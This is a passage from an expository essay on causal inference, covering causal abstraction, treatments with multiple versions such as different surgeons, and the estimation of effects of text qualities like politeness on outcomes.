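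The method is not guaranteed to find a useful summary. The groups may be barely coarser than the exact states, and Chalupka and colleagues conclude that whether large-scale causes exist in a given system is an empirical question. They are likely to be hard to find for a reward model, because almost any change of wording can shift its score slightly, so a strict grouping might put nearly every response in its own group. In practice, it is enough if the effect on the score varies little among responses with the same attribute value, compared with how much it varies between values.

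Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing their own conditions in a similar way, since a simple model that is slightly wrong may be more useful than an accurate, complicated one. This requires a way to measure the error. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes a setting of the coarse variable and draws at random one detailed state compatible with it. The measured error therefore depends partly on how likely each compatible state is to be drawn, so we again have to choose probabilities for the different ways of reaching a medium total.

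### Conditions for a whole model

A coarse model may contain many variables, and Rubenstein and colleagues define a condition that covers all of them together, called an exact transformation. It requires two calculations to agree for every permitted intervention. In one, you intervene on the detailed variables, work out what happens and then summarise the result. In the other, you translate the intervention into the coarse model and work out what happens there. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition under the original risks, because raising HDL and raising LDL translate into the same change in the total but lead to different amounts of heart disease.

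They prove that averages can pass this test in a linear model, where each cause adds a fixed amount to each outcome per unit of change. Every cause must have the same total effect on the outcomes. Suppose one cause adds 2 to a first outcome and nothing to a second, while another adds 0.5 to the first and 1.5 to the second. Each adds 2 in total, so raising the average of the causes by one unit always raises the average outcome by 2. The effect on the first outcome alone is still ambiguous, because it is 4 if only the first cause changes and 1 if only the second does.

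Beckers and Halpern (2018) say in *Abstracting Causal Models* that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ should not be replaced by $X+Y+Z$ if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also argue that exact transformation is too permissive. Suppose two models each have only one starting state with nonzero probability, and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. Each model can then count as an exact transformation of the other, even if the two are unrelated. A coarse model can therefore pass because there were few interventions or starting states to test it against.

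Under their stricter definitions, the match must hold for every probability distribution over starting states, and the mapping from detailed states to coarse ones determines how interventions are translated. The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires each coarse variable to be computed from its own separate cluster of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the field's paradigmatic notion.

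Separate clusters matter because summaries that share parts may be impossible to set independently. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, with one variable counting the black pixels in the upper half and another counting those in the left half. If the first count is 5,000, the whole upper half is black, so the second count must be at least 2,500 and cannot be set to 1,000.

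### Which changes are allowed

All these definitions depend on which interventions one permits. In *A Unified Theory of Scale* (November 2026), Huang proved exactly how the answer depends on them for averages in a linear model. Huang studies geographical data, which agencies often publish only as averages over zones. For example, a district might have two equally populous neighbourhoods, where cutting pollution by one unit reduces illness by 2 units in the first and has no effect in the second. A council could cut the district's average pollution by one unit in different ways. Cutting one unit in both neighbourhoods would reduce average illness by 1 unit, cutting two units in only the first would reduce it by 2, and cutting two units in only the second would not reduce it at all.

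In the general theorem, $w_i$ is the weight of place $i$ in the average, $\beta_i$ is the effect there of one unit of change, and $s_i$ is the size of the change made there. Setting the average has a well-defined effect if and only if there is a single number $b$ such that

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\beta_i - b)\,s_i = 0$$

for every permitted pattern of changes. In other words, the weighted change in the outcome is always $b$ times the weighted change in the cause. If any pattern is allowed, the condition holds only when all the $\beta_i$ are equal. If the only permitted change is the same shift everywhere, it always holds, and $b$ is the weighted average of the $\beta_i$.

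Any fixed recipe for changing the average gives a definite effect, and a uniform shift is only one such recipe. By the same formula, the effect is 2 if changes are permitted only in the first neighbourhood and zero if they are permitted only in the second. The uniform shift therefore doesn't reveal the true effect of the average, and a researcher who reports an effect has to report the recipe with it.

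You can also specify a recipe by saying what stays fixed. Holding the difference between the neighbourhoods fixed means both shift by the same amount, while holding the second neighbourhood fixed puts the whole change in the first. In an example from Spirtes, two variables each take the value 0 or 1, and a third indicates only whether they match. You can change the third by flipping either of the others, and neither choice is more natural because the two are symmetrical. Spirtes adds that the problem doesn't seem to arise in linear models with Gaussian (bell-shaped) variation. It can arise in Huang's model, if all patterns of change are allowed. The random terms cancel when you compare two interventions, so their distribution makes no difference.

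In *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that even the direction of causation can depend on which changes are permitted. Suppose one firm's advertising determines its sales, while a second firm's sales determine its advertising spending. Someone who can intervene only at the first firm will find that average advertising across the two firms affects average sales and not the reverse, while someone who can intervene only at the second will find the opposite. Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose choosing a set of elementary actions first and defining the causal direction by what those actions change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes a related argument, with an example in which a formally correct abstraction turns a model that predicts interventions correctly into one that doesn't. Researchers therefore also need to say which real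 actions count as setting each variable.

### Does Pearl's defence of pressure apply?

Pearl defended gas pressure as a cause even though people can change it only by changing something else. In a later paper, *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), he includes cholesterol level among the variables that nobody can set directly. He argues that the effect of setting such a variable is still worth knowing, for instance as a theoretical limit on what future interventions could achieve.

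This is reasonable for LDL, since a future drug might change LDL and nothing else. Total cholesterol has a different problem, because Pearl's operation would delete the equation that defines it. If you then set the total to a new value and left HDL and LDL as they were, the total would no longer equal the sum of its components.

The result then depends on how we write the equation for heart disease. Suppose a woman has low HDL and low LDL, which gives her a risk of 0.4 under the original risks, and we set her total to medium. If the equation uses HDL and LDL, her risk stays at 0.4 because neither has changed. We could also write the equation using the total and LDL, since together they determine HDL. A medium total with low LDL implies high HDL, so her risk becomes 0.1. If the equation uses the total and HDL instead, her risk becomes 0.8. The three equations give different effects for the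 total even though they assign the same risk to every person who could exist.

Pearl could reply that a structural equation has to contain the things the body responds to, which in this model are HDL and LDL. That is a good reason to prefer the equation that contains them, but it means that total cholesterol only reflects HDL and LDL and has no effect on heart disease. He could instead treat "set the total to medium" like "paint the wall red or blue", an instruction that he concedes produces a range of values. He would then give the same answer as Spirtes and Scheines, 0.1 or 0.8.

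Pressure avoids this difficulty for many outcomes because they depend on the things that determine pressure only through the pressure itself. Doubling the amount of gas in a steel cylinder kept at 27 °C doubles the pressure. Heating the original amount of gas to 327 °C also doubles the pressure, because it doubles the absolute temperature. The force on a given area of the wall is the same either way, so pressure has a determinate effect on that force. It has no determinate effect on the hand of someone who touches the cylinder, because only the heated cylinder would burn it.

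So Pearl's defence can cover a variable that is only a function of others, but whether it does depends on the outcome being studied. For example, the number of characters in a response has a definite effect on a reward model's score only if all the permitted ways of reaching a given length lead to the same score.

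## Surgery by different surgeons: averaging over versions of a treatment

When different ways of setting a variable lead to different outcomes, a researcher can decline to give a single effect, as Hernán does for obesity, or can average over the different ways. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) explains what this average means and what data it requires. Its main example is an operation that several surgeons perform with different results. A patient deciding whether to have the operation may have no say in who performs it, but she can still sensibly ask whether it would improve her chances.

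### An outcome for each surgeon

Let $Y(a,k)$ be the outcome a person would have under treatment $a$ delivered by version $k$. Here $a$ is 1 for surgery and 0 for no surgery, and $k$ identifies the surgeon. Consistency now applies to the combination, so if surgeon 2 operated on a patient, her observed outcome equals $Y(1,2)$. In this notation, treatment-variation irrelevance means that

$$Y(a,k) = Y(a,k') \ \text{ for every person and every pair of versions } k, k'$$

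If this holds, the surgeon makes no difference and we can go back to writing $Y(a)$. The condition is easier to satisfy when the outcome is coarse. In VanderWeele's example, we record only whether blood pressure is above or below 130, so two versions that lead to readings of 118 and 124 count as having the same outcome.

If it fails, VanderWeele and Hernán add a second quantity, $K(a)$, the version that a person would receive if she had treatment $a$. For a patient who had surgery, $K(1)$ is the surgeon who operated. For one who did not, it is the surgeon who would have. The overall effect is

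$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,K(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,K(0))]$$

This compares a world where everyone has surgery, each from the surgeon she would actually get, with a world where nobody has surgery.

In this invented example, 60 per cent of patients survive without surgery, and survival with surgery depends only on the surgeon. Two hospitals employ the same three surgeons but divide operations among them differently, and neither hospital chooses the surgeon based on the patient.

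| Surgeon | Survival | Difference from no surgery | Share at first hospital | Share at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 20% | 70% |

Survival with surgery at the first hospital is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.71, so the overall effect is +0.11. At the second hospital, it is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.57, so the effect is −0.03. If each hospital ran a large, faultless randomized trial, the first would correctly find that surgery increases survival among its patients, and the second would correctly find that it reduces survival among its patients.

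VanderWeele and Hernán therefore warn that "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous unless it refers to the current way of assigning versions. The control can have versions too. If a few of the patients who don't have surgery receive an excellent drug, giving that drug to everyone might work better than surgery by any of the three surgeons, even though surgery does better on average than what most unoperated patients get now.

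### What researchers have to measure

In a randomized trial, researchers can estimate the overall effect of surgery without knowing who operated on whom, because the mix of surgeons that patients would get if they had surgery is similar in both groups.

Without a lottery, they have to adjust for two kinds of characteristics. Those in the first group, $C$, affect the outcome directly as well as the treatment or its version, as the severity of the illness might. Those in the second group, $W$, affect both whether someone has surgery and who performs it, but have no other influence on the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán suggest a patient's health plan as an example. If researchers have measured both, average survival with surgery is

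$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,K(1))] = \sum_{c,w} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=1, c, w]\,P(c,w)$$

In words, they average the outcomes of patients who had surgery within each group with the same characteristics, then weight these averages by each group's share of the whole population. They do the same for patients without surgery and subtract that result from the first. Positivity must also hold, now for every combination of $c$ and $w$.

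The health plan, $W$, is easy to overlook because it doesn't directly affect the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán give a numerical example of the error that results from leaving it out. Half of the population has each of two plans. Under the first plan, 20 per cent have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 42 per cent of the operations. Under the second, 60 per cent have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 72 per cent. The chance of a good outcome is 0.5 without surgery, 0.7 with surgeon 1 and 0.9 with surgeon 2. If everyone had surgery, surgeon 1 would do 57 per cent of the operations, and surgery would raise the average chance of a good outcome by 0.286. But three quarters of the patients who actually had surgery belong to the second plan, so surgeon 1 did 64.5 per cent of the operations in the data. Comparing patients who had surgery with those who didn't therefore gives an effect of 0.271. Adjusting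 for the plan gives the correct 0.286, even without a record of which surgeon operated.

Other questions need different data. To compare two particular surgeons, researchers must know who operated and measure $C$, but they can ignore $W$. They can also ignore $W$ if they only want to know how much surgery helped the patients who had it, provided there is only one version of not having surgery. Those patients' outcomes with surgery are already in the data, so researchers need to estimate only their outcomes without it.

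*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* describes this difference for liver transplants, where the versions are livers of different quality. An earlier method estimated the benefit among patients who had received a transplant, so it had to predict only how long they would have lived without one. It is harder to predict how patients who did not receive a transplant would have fared with one, because that depends on which liver they would have received. The paper treats "no transplant" as having a single version, which may be close enough for survival, although patients who don't receive a transplant don't all get identical care. *The meaning of confounding adjustment in the presence of multiple versions* (2019), which studies transplants from donors who died of drug overdoses, recommends first describing the ideal randomized trial and then choosing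 what to adjust for, because that choice depends on which versions the trial would include.

### Taking the result to another hospital

Hernán and VanderWeele call a treatment with several relevant versions a compound treatment. In a companion paper, *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), they argue that an effect found in one population may not apply to another if the versions differ. The first hospital's +0.11 would be wrong for the second, even if the two had identical patients and equipment, because the mix of surgeons differs.

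A different mix of surgeons can give the same effect by coincidence. A hospital where surgeon 1 did 70 per cent of the operations and surgeon 3 did the rest would also get +0.11. But we can know this only from each surgeon's results, which would let us calculate the effect for any mix. A study that reports only the overall effect doesn't allow that calculation.

The mix of surgeons also has to match within each kind of patient. Suppose half the patients are frail. One surgeon raises survival by 0.3 for frail patients and 0.1 for robust ones, while a second raises it by 0.1 for everyone. Each does half the operations. If the first surgeon takes all the frail patients, the overall effect is 0.2. If she takes all the robust ones, it is 0.1, even though each surgeon still does half the operations.

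Researchers who have data on versions can specify a different mix from the existing one and estimate what would happen under it. Pearl conceded that "exercise at least half an hour each day" leaves open what to do. VanderWeele and Hernán describe two ways to complete this instruction, both used in an earlier study of heart disease. In both, people who already exercise for at least 30 minutes don't change their routine. Everyone else either exercises for exactly 30 minutes or gets a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already do at least 30. The second option involves more exercise, so the two can have different effects on heart disease. Researchers can use the same approach to study inequality in care. If black and white patients are equally likely to be put on a certain kind of ventilation but hospitals monitor white patients more carefully, researchers can estimate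 how many more black patients would survive with the monitoring that white patients get.

### When the version comes first

In surgery, the patient first decides to have the operation and then gets a surgeon. With other treatments, something specific happens first, and a researcher later puts it into a broad category. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with a study of 229 older adults in Chicago, which measured loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80 and later measured depressive symptoms on a scale from 0 to 60. When a researcher classes everyone who scored above 35 as lonely, the lonely group scores 2.44 points higher on depressive symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics.

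Here $K(1)$ makes little sense. Nobody becomes "lonely" first and then gets a score of 41, so there is no particular score that a contented person would have had if she had been in the lonely group. VanderWeele and Hernán use the scores of similar people instead. If $Y(k)$ is the outcome at score $k$ and $l$ stands for the measured characteristics, the adjusted difference equals

$$\sum_{l,k} \mathbb{E}[Y(k) \mid l]\,\big[P(k \mid A=1,l) - P(k \mid A=0,l)\big]\,P(l)$$

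provided that the characteristics include every common cause of loneliness and depression. This is the result of an imaginary trial. Each person in one arm is given a loneliness score drawn at random from those of similar people above 35, and each person in the other arm gets one drawn from similar people at 35 or below. The 0.61 risk at medium total cholesterol can be read in the same way.

Sometimes either the treatment or the version can reasonably be treated as coming first. A person might decide to exercise for at least 30 minutes and then choose how long to go on, or might just stop after 43 minutes and so count as having exercised for at least 30. In research on text, a researcher who asks a language model to make a response more complex chooses the treatment first. The model then supplies a version, so $K(1)$ is the text it would write. If the researcher instead sorts existing responses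 into long and short, the versions come first, and no particular text is the long counterpart of a given short response.

Averages of this kind are more misleading when the category is a total. In *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) study the total hours that children spend on enrichment activities such as homework, music lessons and sport. Suppose, with invented numbers, that homework raises a child's test score by 5 points and music and sport raise it by 1 point each. If the children with one activity all do homework, and the children with two all do music and sport, then going from one activity to two appears to lower the score by 3 points, even though every activity helps. This would happen even if children were randomly assigned to these combinations, because the second group does music and sport instead of homework. Caetano and colleagues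 call this an incongruent comparison. In their data, such comparisons received at least 30 to 40 per cent of the weight in some estimates, and estimates that excluded them were roughly twice as large.

### Recorded and hidden versions

If the data show which version of a treatment each person had, researchers can check how much the version matters. Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues (2018), in *Causal inference with two versions of treatment*, compare 591 men who played American football at high school in Wisconsin in the 1950s with 1,290 who played no contact sport. The outcome is how many words from a list of ten the men could recall at about ages 65 and 72. The comparison group has two versions, because some of these men played sports such as baseball and others played no sport. Analysing the two separately would leave fewer men in each comparison and make the results less precise.

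Hasegawa and colleagues instead report two intervals. The first assumes that football has the same effect whichever version one compares it with. If playing football was effectively random among the matched men, this interval runs from a loss of 0.31 words to a gain of 0.10, which is small compared with the half-word that the men lost on average between the two tests. The second interval is designed to contain both effects if they differ, and adding it does not widen the first. If only one of the intervals includes zero, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the versions are equivalent. Hasegawa and colleagues don't treat a failure to detect a difference between the versions as proof that there is none.

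Hidden versions are harder to deal with. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) tries to recover them by fitting a statistical model with several unobserved components, but the components correspond to real versions only under a further assumption. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, leave the versions hidden and ask how much they could distort the result. Let $\psi$ be the average difference that treatment makes to people's chances when it comes about naturally, along with whatever versions naturally accompany it. Let $\tau$ be the average difference if someone intervened to set the treatment, and let $B = \psi - \tau$ be the bias. If other methods have shown that $\psi$ lies between $L$ and $U$, then

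$$L - B \le \tau \le U - B$$

Their first illustration is a golf hole on which players normally need three shots. In made-up data, 10 per cent of the players who use a putter for their second shot finish in two shots or fewer, against 1 per cent of those who use an iron. Better golfers putt more often at that stage, but under Knaeble and colleagues' assumptions about chance, differences between golfers can't explain the whole gap, and $\psi$ is between 0.05 and 0.43. But the ball's position is a version of the treatment, since players putt when their first shot has landed on the green. If the ball's position accounts for 0.05 or more, which Knaeble and colleagues find plausible, putting itself may have no effect.

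They then apply the method to a survey of 6,605 people, in which about 34 per cent of marijuana users and 3 per cent of everyone else had used hard drugs. Using studies of identical twins to judge how much of this behaviour is due to chance, they put $\psi$ between 0.15 and 0.52. Something that happens after conception therefore seems to lead to hard drug use, but it could be something that tends to accompany marijuana use, such as drinking or a run of misfortunes. A bias of 0.15 would be enough to remove the evidence that marijuana is responsible.

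The bias can also hide a real effect. In a trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, 162 of 21,720 unvaccinated people fell ill, against 8 of 21,728 vaccinated people. Nobody knew who had received the vaccine, so Knaeble and colleagues take $B$ to be about zero. If people had known, the vaccinated might have taken more risks and the unvaccinated fewer, and the two groups could have had similar rates of illness even though the vaccine worked.

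The calculation gives a threshold, such as 0.15 for marijuana, that a sceptic's explanation has to reach. The method doesn't estimate $B$, so in the golf and marijuana examples Knaeble and colleagues argue for a value from general knowledge, and someone else could argue for a smaller one.

### Using the average to make decisions

VanderWeele accepts much of the objection that an average over unknown versions is useless for decisions because nobody can carry out the trial it describes. Researchers who don't know what the versions are can't say precisely what the average means, assign people to the versions, or tell whether they have adjusted for the right characteristics. The meaning of the average also changes with the characteristics researchers adjust for, since fewer versions may be possible among people who are alike in more respects. VanderWeele and Hernán say that the intervention corresponding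 to their own loneliness example could not realistically be carried out.

VanderWeele replies that this interpretation "may be the best we can do" for a compound treatment if we want a number with a causal meaning, and that it may suggest where to look for useful interventions. The surgery example supports a stronger defence for some decisions. A patient at the first hospital who can't choose her surgeon should use the +0.11, because it averages over the surgeons she might get. A health authority choosing between surgery and radiation for thousands of patients also needs an average, because it can't send them all to the best surgeon.

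The average effect is a poor guide for someone who can change which surgeons operate. At the second hospital, surgery lowers survival by 0.03 on average, so closing the surgical unit would be better than leaving it as it is. But if the hospital stopped only surgeon 3 from operating, and that surgeon's patients went without surgery, survival would be 0.04 higher than if nobody had surgery. The manager can discover this option only from the separate results for each surgeon.

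## Politeness in written complaints: qualities of a text as treatments

Nobody can list all the texts that count as a polite complaint, and those texts differ in much besides politeness. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) nevertheless set out to estimate how a complaint's politeness affects whether a company deals with it within 15 days. They used complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards each complaint to the company concerned and records how long the company takes.

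Pryzant and colleagues paired each promptly handled complaint with the most similarly worded slowly handled one and kept the 4,000 closest pairs. A program trained on hand-labelled examples then scored these complaints for politeness. They counted the top quarter as polite and the bottom quarter as impolite, and discarded the other 4,000 complaints. They used five methods to estimate the effect of politeness on the chance of a prompt response.

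| Method | Estimate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Adjusting for product and company | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| The same, after relabelling some complaints as polite | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Adjusting for the text as well, with the original labels | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Adjusting for the text as well, after relabelling | 10.3 | 2.1 |

Pryzant and colleagues say that the effect grows as they adjust for more information. This explains part of the increase, but the largest jump, from 4.0 to 9.6, comes from relabelling. A second program moves complaints from the impolite group to the polite one if they resemble polite complaints. This changes what counts as polite, so the two estimates are for somewhat different treatments. The pairing guaranteed that half of the 8,000 complaints had a prompt response, so the figures may not hold for complaints in general. Pryzant and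 colleagues call the study a pilot and conclude only that perceived politeness may speed up responses.

### What the writer intends and what the reader perceives

A complaint can be polite in the sense that its writer meant to be polite, or in the sense that its reader finds it polite. Let $T$ be 1 if the writer intends politeness, let $\tilde{T}$ be 1 if the reader perceives it, and let $Y$ be 1 if the response is prompt. Pryzant and colleagues define an effect for each, using Pearl's *do* operation:

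$$\psi^{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}[Y; do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y; do(T=0)]$$

$$\psi^{\text{reader}} = \mathbb{E}[Y; do(\tilde{T}=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y; do(\tilde{T}=0)]$$

"Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties" aims to estimate how a writer's choice to be polite affects how quickly a complaint gets a response. It treats this effect as well defined because one could in theory tell people to write politely or not. But the reader decides how quickly to respond, so the paper estimates the effect of the politeness the reader perceives, then argues that the two effects are equal.

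The effect of telling people to be polite can easily differ from the effect of perceived politeness. Suppose that perceiving politeness makes a clerk 10 percentage points more likely to respond promptly. Clerks find 70 per cent of complaints polite if the writers try to be polite, and 20 per cent if they don't. Telling people to be polite then raises the chance of a prompt response by only 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If people who try to be polite also leave out awkward facts, and this lowers their chances by 8 points, the instruction lowers their chances by 3 points overall, although the effect of perceived politeness is still 10 points.

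Pryzant and colleagues assume that changing the writer's intention doesn't change the text's other qualities, which rules out the lost facts. They also assume that readers always perceive what writers intend, which rules out the misunderstandings. The second assumption is reasonable for a product review with a star rating, but less so for politeness, since a phrase like "with all due respect" can offend even when the writer means to be polite.

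Their data contain only a program's labels, not intentions or perceptions. They prove that errors in the labels shrink the estimate. For example, if clerks would disagree with 10 per cent of the "polite" labels and 10 per cent of the "impolite" ones, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 8. The errors can't reverse the sign, provided that the program does better than chance and that politeness either helps in every text or hurts in every text, though this last condition is a strong one.

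Pryzant and colleagues also tested their method on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. In one simulation the true effect was 9.9 points. The full method gave 9.4, and an unadjusted comparison gave 6.8. In a deliberately difficult simulation the true effect was −15.0. Adjusting only for product type gave +6.3. The full method gave 0.5, with a standard error of 1.3, so it avoided a confident error about the sign but failed to detect a large effect.

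### Randomizing texts does not randomize politeness

Suppose researchers write some polite complaints and some rude ones, then assign them to clerks at random to test whether politeness speeds up the response. Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that random assignment is not enough to isolate the effect of politeness. It makes the two groups of clerks alike on average, but the complaints can still differ in other ways. If the polite complaints are also clearer, the faster response may be due to clarity. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing, in which an unmeasured quality varies with the measured one and researchers attribute the effect of both to the measured one.

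They call politeness a latent treatment, because one can change it only by changing the text, which may alter something else too. They reviewed 51 articles that two leading political science journals published between 2015 and 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66 per cent were open to aliasing, and 97 per cent used a single text for each condition. Using a single text is a problem even without aliasing. If a polite letter and a rude one differ only in politeness, the experiment measures the effect of politeness in that letter, and the effect could be different in another.

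Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition, measuring the texts' other qualities and adjusting for them. They did this in an experiment on whether information about US legal commitments increases support for protesters in Hong Kong. They ran it twice and found a substantial effect both times.

Their definition of the treatment differs from both of Pryzant and colleagues' definitions. A program or a person applies a coding rule to label each text using only its words. A complaint that meets the rule counts as polite even if the clerk doesn't notice the politeness, and such oversights are one reason the effect may be small.

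### Natural and isolated effects

Aliasing is a problem only if one wants the effect of politeness by itself. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define a natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define an isolated effect, which excludes it. Let $a$ be 1 if the coding rule labels a text polite and 0 otherwise, let $c$ describe the rest of the text, and let $m(a,c)$ be the average outcome when people read such a text. Then

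$$\text{natural effect} = \sum_c m(1,c)\,P(c \mid a=1) - \sum_c m(0,c)\,P(c \mid a=0)$$

$$\text{isolated effect} = \sum_c \big[m(1,c) - m(0,c)\big]\,P^*(c)$$

The natural effect compares polite and rude complaints with their usual contents, while the isolated effect compares them with the same contents, in proportions $P^*$ that the researcher chooses.

If readers are assigned texts at random, the natural effect is the average outcome for polite texts minus the average for rude ones. It therefore has the same form as the weaker reading of "this model rewards helpfulness", which compares different responses with each other. It is causal only in the sense that giving a reader a text drawn at random from the polite texts, instead of from the rude ones, changes the outcome by that amount on average.

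The effects can be far apart, as an invented example with two attributes shows. Some complaints are polite, some include details such as dates and account numbers, and the chance of a prompt response depends on both.

| | Rude | Polite | Effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without details | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| With details | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Perhaps the company fears that an angry customer with good records will sue. Half of all complaints are polite, and 20 per cent of the polite ones and 80 per cent of the rude ones have details. The natural effect is

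$$(0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.70) - (0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.80) = 0.54 - 0.70 = -0.16$$

We have to choose $P^*$ to calculate the isolated effect. Lin and colleagues suggest two practical choices: the mix of contents in the whole collection, or the mix among texts that have the attribute. Half the complaints in the whole collection have details, which gives 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05. A fifth of the polite complaints do, which gives +0.14. One could also use the mix among the rude complaints, which gives −0.04, to ask whether their writers would have done better to be polite.

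So the natural effect is negative, and the sign of the isolated effect depends on the mix. Someone with a finished draft should look at the row of the table that describes it, since none of these numbers would help them.

The isolated effect depends on the mix of complaints because politeness helps some and hurts others. If politeness added the same amount to every complaint, the isolated effect would be the same for any mix. Fong and Grimmer call this the assumption of no interaction, and a study with one text per condition needs it for its results to generalize. Even under this assumption, the natural effect could have the opposite sign. If politeness always added 0.10 and details always added 0.40, the isolated effect would be 0.10, but the natural effect would be 0.10 + 0.40 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.14.

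In 2023 Lin and colleagues chose the natural effect because qualities like optimism and positive emotion nearly always occur together, and it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would be. Their 2025 paper gives a reason to want separate effects instead. When machine-generated texts contain both factual errors and inflammatory language, someone deciding which to tackle needs to know the effect of each.

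### Deciding what the rest of the text is

The example above treats details as the only thing in a complaint besides politeness. If "the rest" instead means every word, the isolated effect is undefined. The coding rule gives each text one label, so two texts with the same words can't differ in politeness. This violates positivity, which text researchers usually call overlap. To avoid the violation, they have to leave something out when they describe the rest of the text. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue that nearly all causal inferences from text depend on some simplified representation of it.

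What counts as part of a quality such as anger is partly a question of meaning. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) note in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that angry reviews tend to use profane language. A researcher studying anger could count the swearing as part of the anger, or treat it as a separate feature and hold it fixed. These choices define different effects, and more data wouldn't show which one is "the" effect of anger.

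Fong and Grimmer say that their definition avoids the overlap problems in Pryzant and colleagues' work. But they also assume that every combination of the other relevant qualities occurs both with and without the treatment. That assumption fails if the other qualities together reveal whether the treatment is present, so the overlap problem still limits which other qualities they can include.

A description that leaves out too much misses things that affect the outcome, while one that includes too much gives away the label. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate with which any method could predict the label from the description, and let $e$ be the probability, given the description, that the text has the attribute. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and ½,

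$$\Pr(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le R/\alpha$$

If a program can tell polite complaints from rude ones with 1 per cent error, then at most 10 per cent of complaints have a probability of being polite between 0.1 and 0.9. The other 90 per cent or more have few comparable complaints with the opposite label.

Lin and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. Their fidelity measure is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the label and the description. Their overlap measure is the average squared weight the calculation gives each text. Lower values are better for both. When $P^*$ is the mix in the whole collection, the overlap measure is the average of $1/e + 1/(1-e)$, which is at least 4. In the complaints example it is 1/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 6.25. If details predicted rudeness with 99 per cent accuracy, it would be about 101, and a few unusual complaints would largely determine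 the estimate.

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews, in five batches of 1,000. They computed an artificial number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They then took one category at a time as the treatment and described the rest of the text using two to nine of the others. With more categories, the estimates generally moved closer to the truth and fidelity improved, but overlap got worse. In a harder version, with internet slang as the treatment, the estimate became less robust once the description had more than six categories. Because the votes depended only on the ten categories and random noise, nobody had to decide what counted as the rest of the text.

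The other test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, in five batches of 1,012. The treatment was which drug the writer took, the outcome was whether they lost more than 5 per cent of their weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true effect. All the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the isolated effect included both the true effect and zero. One detailed description, an embedding called MPNet (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text), had by far the worst overlap. Cutting it to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. The test shows that the choice of description matters, but it provides little evidence of how well the method isolates a quality of writing, because a drug is not one.

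Lin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume some overlap in practice, because every description leaves something out. This argument is weak, since a description can omit a lot and still reveal the label.

Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the treatment before computing the description. "I loved this book" becomes "I this book", which still shows that the review is about a book. In their simulations, this improved overlap and reduced bias. The method works best when a list of words defines the treatment. They say it could also work for politeness if the researcher can identify the cues that make a text polite. Choosing those cues also defines politeness for the study, so if the cues are "please" and "thank you", the study estimates the effect of those words.

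### Writing the texts with a language model

Researchers can also generate texts instead of collecting them, as Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some with a recognisable meaning. They strengthened one feature while the model wrote. Using 300 texts from each of three collections and 25 strengths per feature, they produced 607,500 responses. They compared responses in which the feature was especially strong with ones in which it was especially weak.

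Strengthening a feature also changes other qualities of the text. In one example, a resident asks a city council to ban leaf blowers, and the model replies as a council member. With the insult feature at strength 0, the reply supports the ban. At 0.2 it courteously opposes the ban, and it doesn't insult the resident until 0.5. Someone who reacts badly to the insulting reply may be reacting to its opposition to the ban rather than to the insult.

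Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for the rest of the response, but they face an extreme form of the overlap problem because embeddings of the responses predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak. They mainly solve this by predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtracting the prediction and adjusting for what remains. They prove that the bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ bounds how much the rest of the text can still differ between treated and untreated responses after the adjustment, and $L$ bounds how sharply the outcome changes with such differences.

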